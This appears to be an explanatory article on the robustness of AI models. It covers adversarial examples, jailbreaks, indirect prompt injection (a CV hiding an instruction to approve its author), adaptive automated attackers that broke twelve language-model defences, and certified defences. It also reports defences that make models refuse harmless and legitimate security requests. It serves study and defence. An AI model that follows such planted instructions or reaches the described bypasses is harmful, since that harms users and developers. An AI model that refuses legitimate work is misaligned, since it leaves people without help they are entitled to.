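# Robustness of AI models to strong attacks and in complex systems, and why current defences fall short

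## What robustness, attack strength and target complexity mean

The robustness of an AI model is how well it keeps working as its developer intends when someone tries to make it fail. Researchers have studied the problem since at least 2004, and interest grew quickly after 2013, once it became clear that tiny changes to an image could fool an image classifier, a program that labels images. Large language models, which write text in reply to a prompt, have the same weakness. So do agents, which are models that act in several steps by calling tools such as a browser, email or a terminal. Most attacks in this field are adversarial examples, jailbreaks or prompt injections.

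### Who attacks whom

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong. The best-known case comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They changed the pixels of a panda photograph by about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. The new picture still looks like a panda to a person, but GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, labelled it a gibbon. Reviews such as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) still reprint the example.

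The three researchers computed whether slightly raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the model's error, then changed every pixel by the same small amount, ε, in that direction. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, these changes shift the output by ε × m × n. The shift therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though each pixel still changes by only ε.

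The attacker here supplies the input, and the victim relies on the model's label for it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a malicious program that a malware detector labels as benign. The program's author is the attacker, and the owner of the computer it runs on is the victim.

A jailbreak is a way for a user to get a model to give help that its safeguards should refuse. In a mild case, the model declines a request, and the user gets an answer by retyping it in Morse code or translating it into Swahili. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, lists both tricks and adds that many current models resist them. The user is the attacker, and the victims are the developer, whose rules the model breaks, and anyone the user harms with the answer. A universal jailbreak is a single jailbreak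 that works on most harmful requests in a domain.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) formally define a successful jailbreak in *SoK*, a survey of the subject. The attacker starts with a harmful request P that the model would refuse, applies a transformation T, and sends T(P) instead. The jailbreak succeeds if a judge finds that the reply fulfils P. The judge has to compare the reply with the original request because the transformed one may look nothing like it.

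Prompt injection is text that makes a model break higher-priority instructions. In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants the text in content the model reads. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025) describes a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The candidate can attack the recruiter this way without ever touching the recruiter's system. In direct prompt injection, the user types the attack to override the developer's instructions (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026, *GPT-Red*).

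David C, who works at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, attributes the weakness to how language models process text. A database can keep commands separate from data, so that nothing in a data field runs as a command. A language model receives one stream of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one, and nothing in that process distinguishes commands from data.

People often use "prompt injection" to mean jailbreaking, a habit Willison (2024) complained about on his software blog. Confusing the two can lead a company to choose the wrong defence. A company can close the account of a user who keeps trying jailbreaks, but if a recruiter's AI model reads a CV containing hidden instructions, closing the recruiter's account would do nothing about the CV.

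### The worst case and the average

Ordinary testing measures an average: a developer draws inputs from a test set and counts how many the model gets right. A test of robustness looks for the worst input within limits that the tester has set in advance. For a classifier f, Carlini and colleagues write one common version as

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'\,:\,D(x,x')<\varepsilon} L\big(f(x'),y\big)\Big]$$

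Here x is an ordinary input, y its correct label, L the penalty for a wrong answer, and D the distance between x and the altered input x′. For each x, the attacker may pick any x′ less than ε away from x, and the formula uses the x′ that gives the largest penalty. For images, D is often the largest change to any single pixel. Setting x′ equal to x reduces the formula to the ordinary average penalty.

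A model can make far more errors under attack than on ordinary inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It got 1.6% of ordinary digits wrong, but 99% of digits altered with ε = 0.25, where the full range from blank paper to ink is 1. A larger network with no special training misclassified 89.4% of digits altered in this way. Training on random noise of the same size made little difference, with error rates between 86% and 90%, but training on the altered digits themselves reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

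Random testing also misses rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure that occurs on one input in a billion. An attacker doesn't choose inputs at random, though, and may find a failing input directly.

Testers can seldom compute the maximum, so they run the best attacks they have. The result is an optimistic estimate of robustness, because someone may always find a better attack. For language models, there is also no agreed distance D between texts. A jailbreak may rewrite the whole request, so testers have to specify what the attacker may write, where, and how many times.

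### What makes an attack strong

A threat model sets those limits by specifying what the attacker wants, knows, can see and can change. One attack can be stronger than another in at least six ways, and a defence that withstands an attack that is stronger in one way may fail against one that is stronger in another.

In attacks on image models, ε limits how much the attacker can change the image. For agents, the limit is usually on where the attacker can make changes. Wallace and colleagues built an automated attacker at OpenAI that could alter only a single tool response or a few unprivileged files, since a real attacker might control a web page that the agent visits but not the search tool that fetches it.

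An attack budget is the amount of queries, computing, money or time an attacker may use. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) treats queries, computing resources and time as three separate limits. The distinction matters for attacks such as GCG, a well-known method that searches for a string of tokens to append to a request. GCG runs for 500 steps with 512 queries at each, or 256,000 queries in total, to find a 20-token suffix. Those queries use processor time if the attacker runs the model on their own machine, but if they go through a company's paid interface, each one is a chance for someone to notice the attack.

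Access comes in three levels, as Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) set them out in *The Attacker Moves Second*:

- With full access, or white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights (the numbers that training has fixed), sees its internal states and can compute gradients, which show how each small change to the input moves the output.
- With output probabilities, the attacker can send inputs and see how likely the model rated each possible next token, but can't look inside.
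- With text only, the attacker sees the finished reply and nothing else.

The last two are both forms of black-box access. Real attackers often have something between full and black-box access. Companies build models that read images partly from public components, so an attacker may know the part that processes pictures and nothing about the rest. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) classes this as a grey-box attack. Even black-box access is enough for prompt injection and the abuse of an agent's tools, according to *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

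An attacker can learn how a defence works, for example from a published paper, without seeing the weights behind it. A static attack is fixed in advance without reference to the defence, while an adaptive attack is designed or adjusted to beat a particular defence. In Nasr and colleagues' tests of twelve defences, knowing how one detector worked raised the attack success rate against it from 76% to 95%. Carlini and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the whole design, following Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography. The defender may still keep a small secret, such as an encryption key, if it is easy to replace after a leak and nobody can work it out by querying the system.

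Skill is the hardest of the six to quantify. It used to mean human skill, but Wallace and colleagues' automated attacker already finds more working prompt injections than the human testers it was compared with.

A defence can work against one kind of attack and fail against another. Gradient masking, for example, distorts a model's gradients so that an attack that follows them fails, even with full access to the weights. But the harmful inputs still exist, and an attacker can find them by sending ordinary queries and estimating from the answers which changes to the input will help. A query limit, by contrast, stops attacks that need many queries but does little against an expert who needs only three attempts.

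Attack success rates from different threat models shouldn't be ranked together, because they measure different risks. For example, *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, contrasts a hidden trigger planted during training with a printed patch that makes a robot fail at its task.

### What makes a target complex

A simple text model takes one message and returns one reply. Most systems now in use do more, and each addition changes what an attacker can reach.

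| Property of the target | What it gives an attacker |
|---|---|
| Kinds of input | Pictures or sound can carry the attack, alone or together with text. |
| Length of context (how much the model reads at once) | There is room for a long run of examples in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. |
| Hidden reasoning (text the model writes for itself before it answers) | Planted text can imitate that reasoning. Wallace and colleagues' attacker wrote a fake search result in this style, and the target took it for its own earlier thinking. |
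| Internal routing (each token passes through a few of many sub-networks) | An input may change which sub-networks handle the request. |
| Tools | A successful attack can send an email or delete a file, where before it could only produce words. |
| Number of turns | The attacker can build up to a request gradually, or split it into steps that look innocent one by one. |
| Number of models | The output of one model becomes input for the next, along with any instructions hidden in it. |

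The damage an attack can do depends mostly on the tools the model can use. David C advises assuming that a prompt injection could do as much harm as an attacker with direct access to those tools. Robots can be attacked in even more ways, and *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) includes attackers who reach the network links, the stored credentials or the messages that robots send each other.

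Added complexity sometimes makes a system harder to attack. For example, a model that reasons before it answers can work out which instruction has priority, and OpenAI trains its models to do so. The effect of each addition therefore needs to be measured. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the effectiveness of safeguards uncertain once models interact with other models, tools and networks.

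### The main families of defence

Developers can write instructions into the prompt, for example telling the model which passages are data that it should not obey. They can also change the model through training. Adversarial training, for example, trains it on attacks so that it learns to resist them. They can add safety classifiers, which are separate models or probes that flag or block harmful inputs or outputs. They can restrict what the system is able to do, for example by giving an agent that reads mail from strangers no tool for sending mail, so that it can't send any even if it is tricked into trying. They can monitor users for signs of misuse and close accounts. A few other methods steer the model's choice of words as it writes. Defence in depth means using several of these together so that one failure is not enough to cause harm.

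How many defences still work depends on the attacker's access to the model. When a developer publishes a model's weights, attackers can run it on their own machines without the developer's prompt, classifiers, system restrictions or monitoring. The defences trained into the model remain, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how users can undo these by training the model further on harmful examples. The report suggests that removing dangerous material from the training data is more durable. By one estimate it cites, this prevents harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards, though the model may also lose some useful abilities.

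### Attack success and over-refusal

The usual score for an attack is its attack success rate, the share of test cases in which it reaches its goal within its budget. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that this rate depends on more than the strength of the attack. Each test case is a goal, such as one harmful request, and counts as a success if any of the allowed attempts works, so allowing more attempts raises the rate even when the attack is no better. The rate also depends on which requests are tested. One published set of "harmful" requests included a question about how to use adult dating apps, which hardly any company's rules would forbid a model to answer.

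Then there is the judge, usually another model, which decides whether each reply counts as a success. If the true success rate is α, the measured rate will on average be

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues work through two systems that attackers beat exactly half the time, with a judge that is right about 80% of the replies from each. Because the judge makes different mistakes on each system, one scores 60% and the other 46%. A reader would take the second for the safer system, and it isn't.

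A buyer needs to know how often a model refuses legitimate requests, which is called over-refusal, as well as its attack success rate, because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, tested eleven defences on six small open models. One defence, Self-Defend, makes the model examine a request before answering. It reduced the share of unsafe requests that the model Mistral accepted from 28% to 1%. However, it also raised the share of safe questions that Mistral refused outright from 0.4% to 80.8% on XSTest, a set of harmless requests with alarming wording, and lowered Mistral's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 55% to 1%. The unsafe requests were plain ones with no jailbreak applied, so the drop in accepted requests measures protection against only the weakest attackers.

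Another defence in the study, a filter for improbable text, did not change the mathematics score and barely changed the share of unsafe requests Mistral accepted (27.5%), but it raised outright refusals of everyday questions from 2% to 43.3%. The filter is meant to catch gibberish suffixes like GCG's, which plain requests don't contain, so its small effect on unsafe requests is not a serious fault. The rise in refusals is more serious, and it is hard to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' recommendation. They still favour the filter as a default for general assistants because of its low overhead and steady benchmark scores.

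Over-refusal depends on the test set as much as attack success does. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), two prompt-based defences led to refusals on fewer than 1% of ordinary science, mathematics and coding tasks. On XSTest, the same defences raised refusals by 8 and 16 percentage points. A developer who tested only the ordinary tasks would have missed this increase.

The people wrongly refused are often those whose legitimate work sounds dangerous. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) covers 2,390 conversations from an authorised competition in defending computer networks, where every request was legitimate. The models refused 12.2% of the requests, and 30.5% of those containing words like "exploit" or "payload". The trade-off between blocking attacks and answering harmless requests can be even worse for models that read images. *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal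 Large Language Models* (2026) tested jailbreaks in the form of comic strips. The two defences that blocked the most attacks raised refusals of harmless requests by more than 80% on several models. A third defence barely affected harmless requests but blocked the fewest attacks of the three.

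## Image classifiers: robust training and certified guarantees

Researchers have studied robustness longest in image classifiers, where attackers and defenders agree on a limit, ε, on how far an image may change. Two kinds of defence have remained effective. Adversarial training makes attacks fail more often, but it doesn't prove that a better attack won't succeed. Certified defences prove that no change below a certain size can alter the predicted label, but that size is small.

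### Training against the worst case

Goodfellow and colleagues trained their network on digits that they had altered in a single step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restated adversarial training as one optimisation problem. The developer looks for weights θ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

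Here δ is the change to the image, and the condition under "max" means that no pixel value may change by more than ε. The part after "min" is the worst-case penalty, which a tester tries to measure and the developer tries to keep small by choosing suitable weights.

Developers approximate the maximum with projected gradient descent (PGD). Despite its name, the method climbs towards higher loss:

1. Start from a random point within ε of the original image.
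2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every pixel value by a small fixed step α in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Pull any value that has moved more than ε from the original back to the limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

Steps 3 and 4 together are

$$x_{t+1}=\text{Proj}\big(x_t+\alpha\cdot\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x_t),y))\big)$$

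For CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 8 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, with seven steps of size 2. A pixel value of 100 could therefore become any value from 92 to 108. The developer then updates the weights as in ordinary training, but uses the altered image instead of the original. By Danskin's theorem from optimisation, this update reduces the worst-case loss for smooth functions. Neural networks don't quite meet the theorem's conditions, but in practice the loss on attacked images fell steadily.

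The trained network labelled 87.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly. Its accuracy was 56.1% against the single-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty, so a tester who used only the single-step attack would have overestimated its robustness by about ten points.

Training on the single-step attack takes less computation, but at large ε the networks learned to recognise only that attack and had no resistance to PGD. Small networks trained against PGD assigned every image the same label, because they could not represent the more complicated boundary needed to keep a whole neighbourhood of each image, rather than just the image itself, on the correct side.

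### Larger changes and other kinds of change

The training objective covers only changes up to ε, so it does not train a model to resist larger ones. Mądry and colleagues plotted accuracy against the attack's ε for a network trained on handwritten digits with ε = 0.3, again on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0.3, the network labelled 89.3% of digits correctly under their strongest attack. Accuracy was equal or better at every smaller ε but dropped sharply soon after 0.3. Some of this drop is unavoidable, since an attacker who can change every pixel's value by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey square.

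Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) report in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that training a classifier against changes within an ℓ∞ limit, which caps the change to any one pixel, gives only limited protection against changes within other limits. The ℓ∞ limit allows a faint pattern over the whole image but rules out repainting one small spot. An ℓ2 limit, which caps the total change (the square root of the summed squared pixel changes), allows that repainting.

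Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, dropped the limit. They searched an image generator for 1,008 pictures that two robust classifiers confidently labelled differently, for example as a lion and a race car, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers used to make the pictures agreed with people about half the time. An average of exactly 50% was guaranteed, because each person's choice matched one of the two disagreeing models. A better test is the 17 other robust models that played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Resistance to small pixel changes evidently hasn't made these models categorise pictures as people do.

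### Defences that only hid the gradient

Adversarial training is slow and lowers accuracy on ordinary images, so researchers looked for alternatives. Many of these turned out to rely on gradient masking, which makes the images that fool a model harder to find but does not remove them.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading 2018 machine-learning conference, all of which claimed to withstand attackers with full access. Seven relied on masking, in one of three forms, and each form had a remedy:

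- Some defences included a step with no usable derivative, such as a filter that cleans the image before the classifier sees it. The attacker runs the filter normally but pretends, when computing the gradient, that it leaves the image unchanged. This is roughly true of a good filter, and the approximate gradient is enough.
- Some added randomness, so that each gradient pointed somewhere different. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
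- Some passed the image through a long chain of computations, in which the gradient shrank to nothing or blew up. The attacker rewrites the problem in other variables that avoid the chain.

These attacks broke six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partly. Accuracy fell to 0% for four of them. Adversarial training, one of the two defences that didn't rely on masking, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, close to what Mądry and colleagues had reported.

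The same work lists test results that should make a tester suspicious. An attack without access to the gradient shouldn't beat one that has it, and a single-step attack shouldn't beat one that takes many steps. An attack with no limit on how much it can change the image should always succeed, so if it doesn't, the attack is flawed.

After this, more new defences were tested against adaptive attacks, rising from almost none in 2017 to about a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Yet in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past all thirteen of the recent defences they tested. Most of these defences added no robustness at all. One network was designed to keep only the largest few outputs of each layer and set the rest to zero, so that tiny changes to the image changed its internal activity abruptly and left no gradient for an attack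 to follow.

The defences' inventors had tested them with attacks that they called adaptive, but often they had reused an attack on an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Some had designed the attack to maximise a quantity that could be high even when the model was not fooled. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. They concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, since no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences.

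### AutoAttack and the current record

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) tried to automate as much of the testing as they could. They found that plain PGD can fail even without deliberate masking. Its step size is fixed, so a poor choice leaves it stuck. Also, when a model is almost certain of the correct label, the gradient of the usual loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Dividing one model's output scores by a constant, which doesn't change its predicted labels, made PGD work on it again.

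Croce and Hein's test, AutoAttack, combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that shorten their steps when progress stalls, and one of these uses a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the model's scores. The third, FAB, also uses gradients. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and instead queries the model up to 5,000 times. They ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Accuracy was lower than the paper had reported in all but two cases, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13 models.

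RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. As of July 2026 its newest entry dated from 2024, according to Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, which compares the leaderboard's models with undefended ones. The leading entries under the ℓ∞ limit were these:

| Images | ε | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Accuracy on ordinary images | Best undefended model, ordinary images |
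|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes, larger photographs) | 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

Accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 rose from roughly 46% to 75% in about seven years of work after Mądry and colleagues. An attacker with full access to the model still succeeds on a quarter of the images, whereas undefended models classify almost all CIFAR-10 images correctly when there is no attack.

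All three leaders use the method introduced in *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024). It takes an adversarially trained network and replaces internal values that are close to their average with that average. This removes small variations that carry little information about the picture but that an attacker could exploit. MeanSparse raised the CIFAR-10 record from 73.71% to 75.28% and the ImageNet record from 59.56% to 62.12%.

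Near the average, however, the replacement step has a gradient of zero, which is one way a defence can mask gradients. AutoAttack's query-based component offers some protection against misleading results, but an attack built for this step would be a better check on gains of two points or so. The maintainers of RobustBench argue that a standard test is usually accurate if the leaderboard restricts which models may enter, and they also accept results from adaptive attacks. Their position is reasonable for a plain network after adversarial training, but weaker for a network with an extra component that breaks the gradient.

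### What compute, data and architecture add

The 73.71% record came from a study of how far scale could take adversarial training. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on up to 100 million synthetic images and fitted the loss to a curve of the form

$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

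N is the number of weights, D the number of training images, and E the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. Better synthetic images lower both B and E. According to the fitted curve, earlier record-holding networks were too large for their data. A network less than a third the size of the previous record-holder, trained with the same compute on more images, beat it by about one point.

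The curve also predicts that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of 2024's leading chips. Each training step already takes about nine times as much computation as in ordinary training, because the developer has to run an attack first.

Bartoldson and colleagues then examined the 2,629 test images on which attacks fooled their best model, and judged that 727 no longer matched their labels. An attacked horse, for instance, might look like another animal to people as well. If people labelled all the remaining test images correctly, they would score about 90%, which matches the predicted plateau. Removing the 727 images raises the model's score from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the human estimate to 96.46%. The judges were three members of the research team and GPT-4, so the figures are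 rough. But the test clearly understates how close models are to human performance, because ε = 8/255 is sometimes enough to change what a picture this small shows.

Larger training sets and larger models make image classifiers only modestly more robust to corrupted images. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, 2025) tested 36 vision models with random noise, masks, blurring and changes of style. Ten times more training data reduced the attack success rate by 3.2% on average, and a model ten times larger reduced it by 13.4%. Some models trained on smaller, carefully chosen datasets did better than others trained on far more images. None of these attacks searches for a model's worst case, so the results don't predict how the models would perform against PGD.

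One explanation for the slow progress is geometric. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from random noise and adjusted it until a network classified it as, say, a cat with at least 90% confidence. They repeated this many times and measured the number of independent directions in which the resulting images varied. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and the "cats" of an undefended network varied in about 3,060 directions, while real photographs of one class varied in about 10. If the images that a network classifies as cats fill nearly the whole space of possible images, every photograph of a dog lies close to one of them.

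Across 18 networks, those with fewer such directions were more robust, but even the most robust remained far from the figure for real photographs. This is only a correlation, and Salvatore and colleagues derive the link to fragility only for a simplified shape. The correlation does fit the finding that scale alone closes the gap slowly.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Papers on robust models usually report accuracy with and without an attack, but not what the same network would have scored without the defence. Bunzel supplied that figure for 184 leaderboard models. Under the ℓ∞ limit, robust models scored 7.6 points lower on ordinary images than matching undefended networks on CIFAR-10, 17.5 lower on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 lower on ImageNet. All the ImageNet matches are exact, but about half the matches overall are approximate because nobody had published a figure for exactly the same network.

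The gap in accuracy on ordinary images between robust and undefended models has narrowed over the years, but even a small gap matters to users who are not under attack. The leading robust CIFAR-10 model gets 6.4% of ordinary images wrong, against 0.5% for the best undefended model, which is nearly thirteen times as many errors. A company that screens uploads from people trying to evade detection might accept that error rate, but one that sorts holiday photographs has no reason to.

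### Deriving a guarantee from noise

AutoAttack can show that an image is vulnerable, but it can't show that an image is safe. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives a method that can, and it works with any classifier f. The method makes many copies of an image x, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value of each copy, and runs f on the noisy copies. The label that f returns most often is the output of a new, "smoothed" classifier.

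Suppose f gives the winning label A to at least a share p_A of the noisy copies, and any other label to at most a share p_B. The smoothed classifier then returns A for every image within ℓ2 distance R of x, where

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33, because 99% of a normal distribution lies below 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. All the other labels together get at most 1 − p_A, so p_B can't exceed 1 − p_A. By symmetry Φ⁻¹(1 − p_A) = −Φ⁻¹(p_A), and the formula becomes

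$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

To see where this comes from, picture the noisy copies as a cloud centred on x. An attacker who changes the image by δ moves the whole cloud by δ. The defender knows only that f labels at least a share p_A of the original cloud as A, and so has to assume the least favourable f that fits this fact. That turns out to be a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to δ, which answers A on the near side and something else beyond it. For the near side to hold a share p_A of the cloud, the boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from the centre. Once the cloud has moved, the share still labelled A is

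$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

Class A keeps its majority as long as this is more than one half. This happens when the expression in brackets is positive, or ‖δ‖₂ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, the guaranteed radius is about 1.16. Guaranteeing a larger radius would require knowing more about f.

### Why the radius has a ceiling

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network. The defender estimates it from n noisy copies and uses a lower bound that holds with high confidence. In the best possible case, all n copies get the label A. If the bound may be wrong with probability α, the most that the defender can then claim is p_A ≥ α^(1/n). Cohen and colleagues used n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, which gives

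$$p_A\ge 0.001^{1/100{,}000}\approx 0.99993,\qquad R\le\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(0.99993)\approx 3.8\,\sigma$$

Even a perfect classifier would hit the same limit on the certified radius. Adding more noisy copies of the image raises that limit very little. A radius of 4σ needs about 218,000 copies, and 5σ needs about 24 million. Certifying one ImageNet photograph with 100,000 copies took 110 seconds on 2019 hardware, so 5σ would have taken more than seven hours.

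The other way to get a larger radius is to raise σ. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so noise with σ = 0.5 drowns most of the detail in a photograph, and f has to name the object from what is left. Accuracy falls for every image, including those that nobody has attacked. The share p_A falls too, and this cancels part of the gain. If doubling σ from 0.25 to 0.5 lowers p_A from 0.99 to 0.85, the radius shrinks from 0.58 to 0.52. The ImageNet results show the trade-off:

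| σ | Ceiling on the radius | Radius tested | Images correct and certified at that radius | Accuracy on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 0.50 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 1.00 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Cohen and colleagues also report 19% at a radius of 2.0 and list σ = 0.5 for it. The listed σ looks like a mistake, since σ = 0.5 can't certify a radius above 1.9 with this number of samples.

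### What the guarantee covers

A certificate is a claim that the label won't change within the radius. The label may still be incorrect, and there is up to a 0.1% chance that the certificate itself is wrong. An attacker may also be able to make the smoothed classifier abstain by finding a change to the image that leaves two labels almost tied.

The certified radii are small in practice. A radius of 1.0 covers changing a single pixel value from black to full brightness, or a thousand values by 8 levels out of 255. But an ImageNet photograph at the usual size has 150,528 values, and changing each by a single level gives a distance of about 1.5. The radius of 0.5 certified for 49% of images therefore doesn't cover a change as faint as the one that made a classifier label a panda as a gibbon. The attacks in the ImageNet leaderboard, which change each value by up to 4 levels, can reach a distance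 of 6.

An attacker can also make changes larger than the certified radius. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes the "Shadow Attack" by Ghiasi and colleagues, which does this while keeping the changes hard to see. The classifier then issues a certificate for the wrong label. The mathematics is still correct, but the certificate does not show that the picture is free of tampering.

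Such a guarantee is hard even to state for text. Raising a pixel value by 1/255 leaves the picture nearly the same, but tokens are discrete, so they can't be changed by a small amount or have small Gaussian noise added to them. Counting changed words is a poor substitute, because inserting "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a paraphrase can replace every word and preserve it. A developer could still prove a guarantee for a fixed list of edits, such as swapping up to three words for synonyms, but someone attempting a jailbreak could make edits that aren't on the list.

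## Twelve language-model defences tested against attackers that adapt

Language models have no such guarantees, so the main evidence that a defence works is that attacks on it have failed. That evidence is weak if the attackers did not try hard.

Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to twelve defences and broke all of them, most with an attack success rate above 90%. Most of the defences' developers had reported rates near zero. The researchers, who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, released their results in October 2025 and presented them at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They criticise earlier tests for reusing a fixed list of old attack prompts, or for running a general-purpose attack such as GCG without adapting it to the defence. Tramèr and colleagues had found much the same fault in tests of image defences five years earlier.

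### One attack loop, four attackers

Every attack in the study repeats four steps:

1. Propose one or more candidate texts.
2. Score each candidate by giving it to the defended system and rating what happens.
3. Select the candidates that did best.
4. Update the candidates, or the way the attacker writes them, and return to step 1.

The four versions of the loop differ in who or what writes the candidates. The gradient version is GCG, which swaps tokens to make a harmful reply more likely. Nasr and colleagues used it against only one defence. They advise against relying on gradients for language models, because a small change in wording can alter the reply unpredictably.

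In the reinforcement-learning version, the attacker is a language model without safety training. It is given the methods section of the paper that introduced the defence at the start. It then writes a candidate attack, receives the target's reply and a score, and tries again, for five rounds per session. After 32 sessions for each test case, training adjusts the model's weights to make the better-scoring attempts more likely.

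The search version does not change the weights. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reads a selection of earlier attempts with their results and writes eight new ones, and a second model rates each from 1 to 10. Scoring near misses gives the attacker guidance before its first success, which a record of only success or failure would not. The program keeps a varied pool of attempts, not just the highest-scoring ones overall, and stops work on a test case after 800 queries.

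The last version uses people, more than 500 of whom entered an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. They could watch an agent's reasoning and tool calls as it processed their text, and they beat all 40 challenges. The contestants and the search program both attempted 29 of the same scenarios. At least one contestant succeeded on each, while the program succeeded on 69%. This comparison favours the contestants, because many people worked on each scenario and the program had a single run. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the program.

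An automated attacker can also learn to raise its score without achieving its goal. In one test, it repeated a phrase many times, which made the target likely to echo it. Such an echo is little evidence that the target obeys planted instructions, so Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand.

### Reminders in the prompt

Three of the twelve defences add text to the prompt. Their premise is that a model misbehaves because it loses track of which instructions to follow, and that a reminder will fix this.

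*Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) proposed marking untrusted text and telling the model never to obey instructions in it. The developer can put symbols around the text, put a special character between all its words, or encode it in a format such as base64. In the paper's tests, Spotlighting reduced the attack success rate from over 50% to below 2%. However, all 1,000 test documents contained variants of one simple attack, which told the model to forget its instructions and reply with a keyword. Prompt Sandwiching instead repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so that the model reads the request last.

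Nasr and colleagues tested both on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks in which an agent reads messages, files and calendar entries, some of which contain planted instructions. AgentDojo's own static attack succeeded in as few as 1% of cases, while the search attack succeeded in more than 95%.

The 1% overstates how much Spotlighting helped, because it comes from adding Spotlighting to Meta-SecAlign, a model already trained against injections, on which the static attack succeeded only 5% of the time without it. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting lowered the static attack's success rate from 30% to 28% and the search attack's from 100% to 99%, so it was of little use even against the static attack. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini is an exception to the more-than-95% figure. On that model, the search attack succeeded in 75% of cases with no added defence, 69% with Prompt Sandwiching and 47% with Spotlighting,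 so Spotlighting may have given it some real protection.

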